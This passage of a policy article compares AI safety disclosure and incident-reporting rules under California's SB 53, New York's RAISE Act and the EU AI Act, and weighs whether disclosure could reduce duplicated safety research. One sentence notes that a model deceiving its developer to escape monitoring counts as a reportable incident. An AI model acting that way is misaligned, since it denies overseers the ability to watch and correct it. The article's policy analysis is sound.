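| Serious incidents | State emergency office, usually within 15 days | State office, usually within 72 hours | Regulator, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
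| Research methods | Not required | Not required | Only as far as the regulator needs them to understand tests and safeguards |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain in general terms what they removed.

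California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries once a year from 2027. It also defines incidents narrowly, so the state will never receive reports of many near misses that other safety teams could learn from. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt.

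New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office could become more expert than a general emergency agency, but it won't necessarily tell one company what it has learned from another.

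The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Following the voluntary EU code is one way to show that they have done so. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance some other way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, including how they tested it and why they consider the risks acceptable. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

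The American rules could change. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan in September 2026, described negotiations over a federal law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty to report only to the government, the public could see less than it does now. Trump suggested at the time that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

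### How much duplicated research could disclosure prevent?

None of these laws requires a company to report a safety method it tried and abandoned, so other companies can still repeat the failure. If a method works and the company relies on it, the public may learn that it exists, but the description can be too general for anyone to reproduce it. The EU's AI Office might learn more, but it has to protect trade secrets.

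Published test results are more useful. If a company reports that it tested whether a model could help make a biological weapon, outside researchers at least know the test exists and can ask about it. They can also see which risks several companies already cover and work on something else. But if a company publishes a score without the method, other teams may rebuild the test just to find out what the score means.

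Incident reports could prevent some repeated accidents if regulators passed on the causes quickly. A yearly summary without names or technical details would come too late and be too vague to help most research teams. California's emergency office could help more by sending developers a short technical warning whenever the same fault appeared at two companies, as long as the warning didn't identify the companies or help attackers.

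Disclosure laws might also discourage some research, because a company that has to publish its test results has a reason to avoid tests that could embarrass it, unless the law requires them. Nobody has measured whether SB 53 has had this effect, and fear of missing a dangerous fault also gives companies a reason to run such tests.

A law meant to reduce duplication would have to cover projects as well as models. It could require companies to register large safety experiments when they start and report the results, including failures, a few months after they end, much as drug companies do with clinical trials. This would give researchers a record of abandoned work, which they now lack. It would also reveal companies' plans to their competitors, and the drug evidence suggests that some companies might then wait for others to do the expensive work. A confidential register would reveal less,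 but somebody would have to read it and be allowed to tell two companies they were running the same experiment.
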